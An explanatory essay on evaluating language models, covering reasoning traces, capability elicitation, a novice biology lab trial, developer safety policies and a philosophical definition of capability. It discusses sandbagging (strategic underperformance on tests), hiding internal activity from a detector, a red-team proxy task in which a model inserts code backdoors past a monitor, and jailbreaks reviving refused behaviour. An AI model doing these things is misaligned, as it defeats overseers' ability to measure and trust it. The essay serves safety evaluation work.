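# Evaluating what language models do when they reason and what they could do

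## How a language model produces an answer, and why one score is ambiguous

Language model evaluation means testing AI systems that generate text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, and working out from the results what they can do. Most tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. Most tests produce a single score, the share of tasks the model got right. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and safety researchers use them to judge whether a model could, for example, carry out a cyberattack.

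A score describes only the answers a model gave under one set of conditions, but people usually read it as a description of the model itself. That reading is more or less safe depending on how the model produced the answers.

### From prompt to answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a rarer one, a few digits or a comma. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Each such calculation is called a forward pass. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design that stacks layers of arithmetic, each working on the output of the layer below.

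A forward pass yields one token. To get a whole answer, software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the function again on the result, repeating until it picks a token that marks the end. The starting text, which contains the question and any instructions, is called the prompt.

The sampling step picks the next token, and it can do so in several ways. Suppose the prompt is "47 × 36 =" and the model gives 60% to 1,692, which is correct, and 40% to 1,682 (treating a whole number as one token, for simplicity). Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so it always gets this answer right. Drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities gets it wrong 40% of the time. The temperature setting, T, adjusts the probabilities before the draw by raising each probability p to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. T = 1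 leaves the probabilities unchanged, T = 0.5 sharpens the split to about 69% and 31%, and T = 2 flattens it to about 55% and 45%. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

Training sets the model's weights. Pretraining adjusts them on an enormous quantity of text so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The weights don't change during an ordinary test.

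The sampling setting alone can change a model's score substantially, even when the weights are fixed. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes models that learned multiplication from data in which some examples showed the full working and the rest gave only the question and answer. When worked examples were scarce, accuracy under greedy decoding stayed near 0% throughout pretraining. In some runs, however, accuracy at temperature 1 jumped to roughly the share of worked examples in the data (about 25% if a quarter of the examples were worked). This is probably because greedy decoding always followed the more common format, the bare answer, which these models got wrong, while random sampling occasionally produced the long format, which they got right. After reinforcement learning, greedy accuracy rose to 100%.

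Many systems also put code around the model. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call this code the harness (others say scaffolding) and say that it builds the prompts, processes the answers, keeps track of the state of the task and calls external tools. A harness with a calculator would easily compute 47 × 36. The background conditions of a test are everything the evaluator sets up around the model while it runs, including prompt format, sampling settings, tools and scaffolding.

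How much the model writes before it answers has also come to matter a great deal. A reasoning model first produces intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, and then gives its answer. To multiply 47 by 36, it might write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, and then add them. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) describe how such models are usually built. Developers fine-tune an existing language model on selected examples of written reasoning, then apply reinforcement learning in formal domains such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Whoever runs the finished model can vary the number of tokens it may use for the trace. In one experiment that Millière and Rathkopf cite, raising this limit alone improved scores on difficult maths and science benchmarks.

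### Why writing steps changes what the same weights can do

A language model may need to write down intermediate results because some steps depend on earlier ones. It cannot add two partial products until it has computed both, and in a forward pass the numbers travel up through the layers only once. A result that appears in a late layer cannot go back to an early layer for more work during that pass. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) explains that a transformer can send the result back only through the text. The model writes the result as a token, and the next forward pass takes that token in at the bottom.

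Brown-Cohen and his co-authors at Google DeepMind also put figures on the limit. They break a network's arithmetic into simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain in which every operation must wait for the one before it. The chain ends wherever the model emits readable text. For Google's Gemma 3 models, their upper bounds run from 4,490 operations for the smallest version they analysed to 11,662 for the largest. The bound for the smallest is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T here is the number of tokens in the text, so doubling the length of the text adds just eight operations to the chain. The growth is slow because a network can sum a long list quickly by adding pairs, then pairs of pairs. Each token that the model writes itself, however, adds another whole forward pass. A trained network may well use much less depth than these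 bounds allow.

Theorists reached the same conclusion in more general terms. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) argues that without intermediate tokens, a network's depth limits how many computations it can do in sequence, and that T intermediate tokens raise that limit to T. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a trace that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size adds little power, while one that grows in proportion to the size adds real power on sequential problems. Such results concern what happens as problems grow without limit, so they don't show how large a sum must be before a particular model fails. Some also rest on unproven conjectures about computation.

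*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with 4 × 23. Working it out in writing requires only one-digit products, multiplication by ten, and addition. A model that has mastered those operations can get the answer without ever having seen a one-digit number multiplied by a two-digit one. To answer directly, a model may have to learn the whole map from questions to products, which takes memory that grows with the square of the number of digits. With written steps, the memory needed stays roughly constant. In practice, models can multiply numbers a little larger than these without writing out the steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications with no written reasoning, but even frontier models fail at five-digit ones unless they can write out their work.

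The size of the effect varies with the task. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) ran the same models with and without written steps on five benchmarks. These are the results for the model it labels Qwen-7B:

| Benchmark | Direct answer | After written steps | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths word problems) | 23.1% | 91.1% | +68.0 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 16.8% | 84.3% | +67.5 |
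| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 74.1% | 78.7% | +4.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science questions) | 90.5% | 90.5% | 0.0 |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 74.4% | 45.7% | −28.7 |

The weights are identical in both columns, but the left-hand column alone would make this model look hopeless at school maths. A longer answer is not automatically a better test of the model, though. Writing one makes little or no difference on the two multiple-choice tests, where recalling a fact often suffices, and it lowers this model's score on the programming tasks, although the other two models in the comparison gained 9.1 and 23.2 points there.

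The content of the extra tokens matters more than their number. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition maths problems immediately, with no working. Putting meaningless filler text before the answer raised its score from 45% to 51%, and repeating the question many times had the same effect. The gain is statistically significant but small compared with the gains in the table. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect something like this. Filler lets a transformer do more work in parallel, but still limits it to problems that split into parallel parts. Because filler holds no intermediate results, the next pass has nothing to build on.

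Much of the recent progress in AI appears to have come from the trace. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that the depth of openly available models mostly follows their number of layers and has grown slowly. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most of the gains in capability since GPT-4 to written reasoning. Its evidence is that the length of task models can manage without a trace has been doubling about half as fast as it has for models allowed to write, for which other researchers measured a doubling time of 182 days. The comparison is rough because the two trends come from different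 sets of tasks.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists and linguists had terms for this sort of gap long before language models existed. The terms date from 1965, when Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in actual situations. Real speech is full of slips, false starts and changes of plan, and people run out of memory or lose track of what they were saying. A linguist who took every slip as evidence about grammar would end up with a bad theory of what speakers know, so Chomsky proposed studying the underlying system of rules.

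Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, drew on developmental psychology to bring the distinction to AI. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But they stare longer when researchers show them an object floating without support, as if surprised, which suggests that the toy-dropping has more to do with clumsy hands. Sometimes the failure remains even after researchers allow for such constraints. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which made it safer to conclude that he lacked the competence.

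Millière and Rathkopf define performance and competence in a way that avoids the dispute over what a language model "knows". Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions, though which conditions count as ideal is disputed. They illustrate the difference with one student who passes a test by cheating, without being competent, and another who knows the material but panics and fails. Their marks alone would mislead an examiner about both students. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models worry almost exclusively about the cheat, and seldom ask whether a failing model might resemble the anxious student. The table above suggests they have a point. They also describe a student who can't solve a problem in her head but solves it at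 once with pen and paper. A model that answers directly is in much the same position as that student without the paper.

### What a score leaves open

Neither a pass nor a fail, then, settles what a model is able to do, and van Duijn and colleagues warn students of the field against both inferences. A score leaves three things unsettled:

1. Could the model do better under other conditions?
2. Did it succeed by the reasoning under test?
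3. Would it succeed again?

A hypothetical example shows how all three can arise from a single multiplication problem. An evaluator wants to know whether a small model can do long multiplication, and asks it for 47 × 36.

The prompt allows only a number, and the model replies 1,682. The marking program records a failure. The evaluator then changes the prompt to allow intermediate steps, and the model writes 1,410, then 282, then 1,692, which is correct. The weights are the same in both attempts. The model had a latent ability that the original test did not bring out, and a report based on the first prompt would have missed it.

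Suppose the evaluator runs the second prompt again and reads the working more carefully. This time the model has written that 47 × 30 is 1,400 and that 47 × 6 is 292. Both are wrong, but the errors cancel and the total is still 1,692, so a marking program that compares only the final number gives full marks. Or the steps may be correct but have had no influence on the answer, because the product appeared in the training text and the model reproduced it from there. The evaluator cares about the exercised reasoning, the process by which the model actually reached its answer on that run, which the mark does not measure. Asking for 47 × 38 as well would help a little, since the model could not answer that by recalling 1,692.

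Finally, the evaluator runs the same prompt twenty times at temperature 1 and gets fourteen right answers. One run would have given her either a pass or a fail, and either would have been misleading. If the true success rate is 70%, two evaluators who each run the question once will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Greedy decoding would remove most of this disagreement, but it would show only the model's most likely path, which is of little use to someone whose product samples at random.

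An answer to one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A model may get a multiplication right twenty times out of twenty because it has memorised the product. Another may get it wrong every time if it has to answer without writing out the steps, but still be able to multiply correctly when it can write them.

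## Deciding whether to test what a model can do or what it does

Few evaluators have time to settle all three questions for every model, so it matters what somebody will do with the result. Suppose a company has built a model that writes and runs code, and a tester sets it a hacking exercise. With a plain prompt, the model breaks into the target machine in 2 attempts out of 100. A specialist then spends a month building a better harness, and the figure rises to 60 out of 100. (These numbers are invented.)

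Both figures are accurate, but they are useful to different people. The company's safety team has to decide whether to release the model to the public, and some users may work as hard on it as the specialist did. The team needs an upper bound, a success rate that nobody it worries about is likely to exceed. The 2% figure is no use for this, and even 60% may be too low. A security firm that plans to run the model with the plain prompt needs the typical success rate, and should expect about 2%. A psychologist may want to know whether the model plans its attack or copies one from its training text. Neither figure helps her, because both include every break-in regardless of method. She needs evidence about the process, and might start by changing the target so that the well-known attack no longer works.

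A tool that succeeds 2% of the time is nearly worthless to the security firm, but it could be good enough for a criminal who can try the same machine 100 times and has to get in only once. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

The safety team and the security firm also differ in how much they want the tester to help the model. The safety team may release something dangerous if it underestimates the model, so it wants the tester to give the model every advantage. The security firm wants the tester to write prompts no better than its own staff will write, because overestimating the model would mean paying for a tool that fails.

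### The case for testing the ceiling

An evaluator usually has a few weeks to test a model before its release, while users have as long as they like afterwards and share what works. If the developer publishes the weights, other developers can also fine-tune the model. A test that copies today's ordinary use could therefore miss what people will get the same model to do next year. OpenAI accepts this reasoning for the most serious risks, and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out to measure "the full extent of model capabilities" both during development and before deployment.

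Even a thorough effort to draw out a model's ability gives only a lower bound on that ability. If the specialist reached 60%, the model can succeed at least 60% of the time with the right help. To treat 60% as an upper bound, the safety team has to assume that nobody else will do much better. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains what this assumption involves.

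Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as one that aims to set an upper limit on some measure of the risk a model poses in a particular deployment. In one example, the risk is that a model hides backdoors (deliberate flaws that let an attacker in later) in a company's software.

1. The evaluators choose a measure of risk, here based on the number of backdoors the model inserts over the whole deployment.
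2. They build a proxy task that resembles the real situation, such as a set of programming problems in which the model tries to insert backdoors while a monitor watches.
3. They elicit the model's best performance. A red team, people who play the part of the attacker, prompts the model to carry out the most promising attacks.
4. They extrapolate from the proxy task to a cautious estimate for the real deployment.

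The bound holds only if the red team is at least as good at this as the people it stands in for. Redwood Research compares the two on labour and skill. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. The red team can't match everyone who experiments with AI models in public, but it can read whatever they publish, as a terrorist could, so it should keep its lead.

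That comparison covers a fixed deployment. Over a longer period, somebody may invent a much better harness or training method, and Redwood Research doubts that a developer could assemble a red team to stand in for the whole research community. It suggests that developers forecast such improvements and repeat their evaluations as methods advance. This works as long as the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can restrict it if a later test goes badly. Once a developer has published the weights, it can still repeat the test but can't withdraw the model.

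The tasks also have to be representative. Evaluators can't let a model attack a real hospital, so they use substitutes that resemble the real task or contain easier parts of it. A substitute that leaves out a difficult step makes the model look more dangerous than it is. The developer may then spend money on unnecessary safeguards, but the result is still a valid upper bound on what the model can do. It is more serious if the substitute is harder than the real task or blocks a route open to a real attacker, because a model that fails the test could still succeed at the real task.

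Finally, the model must not be holding back. Sandbagging is strategic underperformance on a test, for example to appear safer. Redwood Research also lists two other, more ordinary causes of a low score. An aversion to harmful tasks may persist after the model is trained to help with everything, or the model may imitate what a person would do when a less human approach would work better.

Evaluators can look for evidence against sandbagging by checking whether a model can think of the strategy at all, whether its scores fall below the trend set by earlier models, and whether it fails easy problems while solving hard ones. Underperformance on a few tasks may also stand out, and ordinary training is more likely to remove the habit if the model underperforms on many. This argument is weaker for unfamiliar abilities. For example, nobody knows how well a model should be able to disguise its internal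 activity from a detector, so a poor score would raise no suspicion. Redwood Research thought the models available at the time were barely capable of this kind of deception, but evaluators have to reassess this for each new generation.

However, a developer can take precautions before it has a reliable bound on what a model can do. In August 2026, OpenAI's Astra model did well enough in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in its framework. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had not classified the model at that level, but it paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It had taken the same approach to biology in 2025. Being unable to rule out the ability was enough reason for caution, but a customer deciding whether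 to buy Astra for security work would want proof that the model had it.

OpenAI reached a firmer conclusion on 1 September. It announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold because, "with the right tools and access", it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. This is a claim about the most Astra can do, and it doesn't establish how often Astra does anything similar for ordinary customers.

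### The case for testing ordinary use

Hardly any users may see the best performance a model can reach. If a specialist needs a month to raise a success rate from 2% to 60%, most users will stay near 2%, and a hospital or bank that plans around 60% will be disappointed.

An evaluator trying to find the most a model can do also has no obvious point at which to stop. When a prompt fails, she can always try another, and she can't infer from one month's gain how much a second month would add. She stops when the money runs out or when several attempts in a row have brought no improvement. The second is the better reason, but a method she hasn't thought of might still improve the result.

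This makes ceilings hard to reproduce and compare. Two teams with different skills and budgets can get different maximum scores from the same model. If one team reports 60% for its model and another reports 45% for a rival model, the gap may be due to the teams as much as the models. A test with a published prompt and fixed settings is much easier to repeat, although the answers will still vary somewhat from run to run.

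Testing ordinary use is also difficult, because evaluators first have to find out how people ordinarily use the model. A fixed prompt written by a researcher may look nothing like what a student or a nurse would type. The most direct solution is to give the model to those people and measure what they achieve with it. This is slow and expensive, but one group has done it for one of the most worrying uses of AI.

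### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Frontier models already beat experts on written tests of laboratory planning and troubleshooting, which is a large part of why governments and AI companies worry about them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial of whether language models also help beginners carry out physical laboratory work related to making viruses.

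The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and assigned them at random to two groups. Both groups could use the internet. One group, of 77 people, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 people could not use any language models. Everyone first received four hours of training in how to use language models. The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone, with goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

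The main outcome, chosen in advance, was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Almost no participants completed the sequence. The table compares the results with people's earlier expectations, including those from a survey of subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction).

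| | Language models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core sequence, survey forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core sequence, result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cell culture, participants with full attendance records | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The nine successes in the third row are too few to show that the models were useless. The group with models succeeded 0.79 times as often as the other group (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds.

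The other results lean towards a modest benefit. The difference in cell culture narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059) and passes it among those who attended at least 35 sessions (P = 0.025). The second comparison is weaker evidence than its P value suggests, because it excludes people who dropped out, who may have differed between the groups. Participants with models also finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

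Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks (the other two were using a pipette accurately and measuring RNA) in a statistical model. They estimate that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Still, the result makes a very large average effect look unlikely for these users and models.

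The trial shows that a high score on a written test is a poor guide to what beginners will accomplish in a laboratory, but it can't show how much of the shortfall the models caused. They clearly caused some of it, because they often gave participants the wrong sequences and products when participants had to choose DNA fragments and reagents. The way people used the models may also have contributed. For example, 40% of the group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells might have helped a model spot a problem. Some of the difficulty also lay in skills that are hard to learn from text, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

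A third group, in which skilled prompters advised the novices on the same tasks, could have helped separate these causes. Without one, the best available evidence is that participants who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, which counts against the idea that people simply needed to ask more questions. This evidence is weak because the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use, and people who were struggling may have asked more. Hong and colleagues conclude that benchmarks may overestimate what models do for untrained novices, and that their own trial may underestimate what more proficient novices could achieve.

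They also warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Somebody planning an attack might have more than eight weeks, more practice with the models and better software around them. The models date from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. On the other hand, the researchers made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker by supplying the laboratory and materials, dividing the work into separate tasks and simplifying some of them.

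### Lacking an ability and not using it

The wrong DNA sequences could mean that the models were unable to work out the right ones, or that they could do so only in response to a kind of prompt that no beginner thought to write. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) list obstacles to making language models safe, including the lack of a rigorous conception of capabilities, the sensitivity of scores to the wording of a prompt, and the failure of many evaluations to take proper account of scaffolding. Each of these can lead evaluators to conclude that a model lacks an ability that it has but didn't use.

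They also separate ability from aim in their definition of alignment. They call a system aligned if it is "trying" to behave as its developer intends, so an aligned system can still fail because its capabilities are limited. A system may also be capable of a task but fail because nothing in the prompt or its training leads it to attempt the task properly.

To find out whether a model failed because it lacks an ability or because of how it was tested, an evaluator has to change the conditions. Suppose a model gives a wrong sequence in reply to a vague question, but a correct one when a biologist adds two relevant details that don't give away the answer. The correct answer shows that the model had the ability and that the wording of the question caused the first failure. If a dozen experts try for a week and the model still gets it wrong, a lack of ability becomes the better explanation, though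 another expert could still get a correct answer.

When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability or may have it and not use it. How much the difference matters depends on the decision. A customer loses the same amount of work either way, but can fix the problem with a better prompt if the model has the ability, and may need a different model if it doesn't. A safety team can be somewhat reassured if the model lacks a dangerous ability, but not if testers failed to bring it out, because a more skilful user may succeed.

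### What company policies and the EU code require

The leading developers have written policies that tie their safeguards to what their models can do. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, set specific figures for testing, such as using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between the tested model and a dangerous level of capability. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these figures with more general requirements that evaluators match the effort expected of potential adversaries and estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. Anthropic explained that specific methods go out of date, and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

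The old rules had also proved hard to follow. In a review of its first year under the policy, available on its website (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques. They had not always let the model write out its reasoning or used best-of-N, which means sampling several answers and keeping the best. Anthropic judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low, but the lack of written reasoning is a significant omission because written reasoning can determine whether a model looks hopeless or excellent at school maths. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed elicitation.

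Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the company could release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. That decision depends on an upper bound on what the model can do, and such bounds became harder to defend. In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

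Anthropic rewrote the policy that same month. The current version, 3.4, took effect in July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer prescribes any procedure for elicitation, so the company decides how much prompting, fine-tuning or computation an evaluation needs. It promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, and to publish reports every three to six months that cover its evaluations, their results and its reasoning. When Anthropic chooses external reviewers for these reports, it looks for people who know how such evaluations can mislead. A reviewer could therefore object to weak elicitation, but the policy contains no fixed standard to cite.

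OpenAI's framework, last updated in April 2025, states more directly that elicitation should detect the particular capability levels at which severe harm becomes more likely, as well as measure the full extent of a model's capabilities. If a model sandbags, the framework calls for finding an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging, or else using a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored without it. The second option depends on good evidence for the bound. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework, so these terms may change.

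The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU AI Act, adds an outside standard. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with the Code and with a Californian law on frontier AI. In it, the company applies the relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation of its approach. Because this is OpenAI's account of its own practice, it can't establish what the Code requires of an evaluator or whether OpenAI's elicitation would meet those requirements.

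Both companies define their lower biological threshold by what a model does for a person. OpenAI asks whether the model gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic asks whether it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Testing the model alone can't fully answer either question, even with a skilled red team, because the person has to understand the advice and carry it out. A trial like the one by Hong and colleagues comes closer to answering them, but it measures what typical volunteers managed in eight weeks, while the thresholds are meant to guard against the most capable and persistent people who fit those descriptions.

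## Defining the ability and the system that is said to have it

All of these policies depend on what "can" means. A developer that promises new safeguards once its model can help a novice make a biological weapon has to decide what would count as being able to help. Philosophers have argued over the meaning of "can" for more than a century, mostly because of its connection with free will. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) draw on that debate to define what it means for a language model to be able to do something. They start with a crude test and correct it in stages.

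### From one right answer to reliable success

The crude test uses one question and one set of background conditions. The model counts as having the ability if and only if it answers correctly.

An evaluator has to decide which questions to ask and what counts as success. To test two-digit addition, she could draw pairs of numbers from 10 to 99 and accept only the correct sum. These choices are harder for less clearly defined abilities. For example, if a company will use a model to sort reviews of romantic comedies, reviews of horror films may be a poor test.

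Even when the questions are good, one right answer doesn't show that a system has an ability, because the answer may be luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random, with equal probability. If asked for 23 + 34 often enough, it will eventually output 57. It has some chance of producing any text that a language model with the same vocabulary could produce, but nobody would say that it can add. One wrong answer doesn't show that a system lacks an ability either, because the prompt may be at fault.

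The obvious fix is to ask many questions and try several prompts. This leads to what Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis: a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. They think most people who build and test models already use this definition. It excludes UNIFORM, and it allows a model to have an ability that a bad prompt conceals.

However, a model can also succeed by coincidence. Suppose the prompt is "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model correctly outputs 57. It has only followed an instruction. The same instruction gives wrong answers for most other pairs of numbers, so this prompt doesn't meet the orthodox standard of reliability. But Harding and Sharadin count any rule for turning a question into an input as a prompting strategy, so an evaluator could use a rule that works out each sum and puts the answer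 in the instruction, such as "output 58" for 24 + 34. The model would then be right every time, and under the orthodox analysis it would count as able to add, even though the evaluator did the arithmetic.

BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but largely by using shortcuts, such as how many words the sentences shared. Its scores fell when researchers tested it on examples where those shortcuts gave wrong answers.

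### Adding a condition about trying

Harding and Sharadin's own definition adds a condition on which outputs count. A model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across the questions whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task.

They say the model is "trying" when its output meets the first half of this conditional, but they don't mean that it wants anything. One explanation of an output is better than another if it better predicts what the model would have produced in slightly different circumstances. For example, if the model is adding, its answer should change from 57 to 58 when 23 becomes 24, whereas the answer should stay at 57 if the model is repeating a number from the instruction.

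This gives them a behavioural test with two conditions:

1. The output changes when the evaluator makes a change that is relevant to the task.
2. The output stays the same when she makes a change that is irrelevant to the task.

The "output 57" prompt fails the first condition. In another example, the prompt contains an instruction to output a random number between 50 and 60, followed by the question 23 + 34, and the model happens to output 57. If the evaluator replaces the plus sign with the word "plus", the model will probably output a different number, and the prompt then fails the second condition.

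A model can pass the test with wrong answers. Suppose a model doesn't carry when it adds, so it gives 51 for 27 + 34. If it also gives 51 for "the sum of 27 and 34" and 52 for 28 + 34, then by this test it is trying to add, even though its answers are wrong.

The evaluator has to choose her changes carefully. Replacing 23 + 34 with 24 + 33 changes both numbers but leaves the sum at 57, so a perfect adder would seem to fail the first condition. A model that multiplies instead of adding would pass under most changes, because its answers also depend on the numbers and not on the wording. To detect it, she needs a change that affects the sum and the product differently. Replacing 20 + 30 with 24 + 25 lowers the sum from 50 to 49 but leaves the product at 600, so a model that answers 600 both times is multiplying.

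### Running the protocol on two-digit addition

Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a procedure:

1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and generate many questions.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions.
3. Put every question to the model under each set and record the outputs.
4. Apply a test for trying, chosen in advance, and discard the outputs that fail it.
5. Check how often the remaining outputs succeed. If they succeed reliably under at least one set of conditions, the model has the ability. If there is no such set, it doesn't.

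Suppose an evaluator draws 200 pairs of two-digit numbers and tries three prompts. For every answer she does two more runs, one with a different number in the question and one with different wording. Here are some invented results:

| Prompt | Correct before discarding | Discarded | Kept | Correct among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two numbers alone, as in "23, 34" | 75 of 200 (37.5%) | 120 | 80 | 72 (90%) |
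| "What is 23 + 34?" | 173 of 200 (86.5%) | 20 | 180 | 171 (95%) |
| The same question after an instruction to output the correct sum, with the sum filled in | 200 of 200 (100%) | 200 | 0 | None |

With the first prompt, the model often continues the list of numbers, which is a reasonable response to "23, 34". When it does add, it is right 90% of the time, so the prompt accounts for most of the low score. The second prompt gives the best evidence that the model can add. Whether 95% counts as reliable depends on the purpose, and Harding and Sharadin set no general threshold. They point out that for a harmful ability, such as producing hate speech, any situation in which the model succeeds may be a concern. The model gets a perfect score with the third prompt, but that score is no evidence that it can add.

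The third result holds only if the evaluator changes a number in the question and leaves the instruction alone. If she runs the new pair through the whole prompting rule instead, the rule will fill in the new sum, the answer will change to match, and the model will pass the first condition without doing any addition.

### What discarding can hide

A high success rate is weak evidence of an ability if it comes from only a handful of outputs. Suppose the evaluator discards 195 of the 200 outputs and the remaining five are correct. A model with a true success rate of 55% would get all five right about 5% of the time. The five may also have been the easiest sums. Harding and Sharadin warn against claiming an ability when the model tries on only a narrow range of questions, and suggest that evaluators might then need to examine the model's internal states.

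If the evaluator discards every output, a literal reading of the definition credits UNIFORM with the ability to add. In elementary logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, and UNIFORM's outputs are never directed at addition, so the conditional is always true of it. Philosophers usually read such conditionals as claims about what would happen if P were true. That reading avoids the absurd result, but the protocol provides no data on what UNIFORM would do if it tried to add. In practice, an evaluator should require a minimum number of attempts before drawing any conclusion about ability.

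Discarding answers that change with the wording can also overstate the accuracy of a model that tries every time. Suppose a model always adds but makes a random error on 20% of runs, and each error is equally likely to produce any of ten wrong answers. Two runs are both correct with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both give the same wrong answer with probability 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004. About 99% of the remaining answers are therefore correct (0.64 out of 0.644), although the model gets one sum in five wrong. The evaluator can reduce this bias by running each version several times and comparing the most common answers. She should also publish the raw score and the number of discards, so that readers can see how much the filter changed the score.

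For dangerous tasks, many of the discarded outputs will be refusals. Developers often train models on human judgements of which answers are better. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often a model tries to do something harmful, and usually doesn't change how often its attempts succeed. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals, can therefore bring the behaviour back. They recommend reporting how often a model tries separately. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that existing measures of such propensities often confuse them with capabilities when situations vary in difficulty.

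Harding and Sharadin sort prompting methods in the same way. Putting solved examples in the prompt helps get the model to attempt the intended task, while asking for written steps makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

### Which conditions count

The definition requires success under at least one possible set of background conditions, but an evaluator tries only a few sets. If she treats those as the only ones, she concludes too much in the last step of the protocol. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise describes the absence of a capability as particularly hard to establish.

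The definition may also be too broad. The condition about trying excludes prompts that contain the answer, but it doesn't exclude a calculator. A model that sends the numbers to a calculator passes the behavioural test, because its answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording does. If the calculator counts as just a background condition, then by this definition the model can add, even if it gets every sum wrong without one. That may be the right conclusion for a customer buying the two together, but it is a strange description of the model alone.

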